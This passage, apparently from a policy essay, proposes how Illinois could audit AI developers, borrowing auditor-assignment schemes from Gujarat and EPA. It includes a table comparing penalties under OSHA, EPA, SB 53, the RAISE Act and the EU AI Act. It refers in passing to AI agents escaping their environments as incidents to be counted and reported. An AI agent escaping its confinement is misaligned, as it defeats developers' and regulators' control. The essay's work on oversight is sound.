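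Illinois could combine the two by borrowing from Gujarat. The state would keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a second team would repeat a sample of the work. With perhaps a dozen developers, this would be easy to administer, but finding the auditors would be harder. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an organisation with so few possible clients can't easily risk losing one. A rule against auditors joining a developer within two years of an audit, like the one in EPA's 2024 rule, would also have more effect in AI than in chemicals, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group.

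AI auditors could not repeat each other's work as easily as auditors in Gujarat, where a second person could put a probe in the same chimney. Two careful teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but they should agree on whether the developer ran the described tests on the released model and reported all the results. The first audits could concentrate on those facts.

### Fines for AI developers

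| Law | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| OSHA's standard | $165,514 for a wilful or repeated violation |
| EPA's rule | About $124,000 per violation per day |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

EPA's maximum penalty exceeds California's $1 million maximum once a violation has lasted nine days, unless a court treats each day of an AI violation as a separate violation. For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 17 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $900 million.

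Few companies pay the maximum penalty, and a developer with investors and business customers may fear a public finding more than the fine. But the penalty matters most for duties whose neglect would otherwise go unnoticed, such as keeping test logs or reporting an escape that harmed no one. A daily penalty like EPA's would work better for these duties than a single fixed sum, because it gives a company that has missed a deadline a reason to report promptly.

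Illinois can also avoid the gap in the chemical record. Its audits don't begin until 2028, so the state has a year or more to count incidents first, using a definition that it then keeps unchanged. The count should include escapes that do no harm, since serious accidents at a dozen companies will be too rare to show a trend. It should also record how much each developer uses its agents. Otherwise, a company that ran ten times as many tests and had twice as many escapes would appear to be getting worse.
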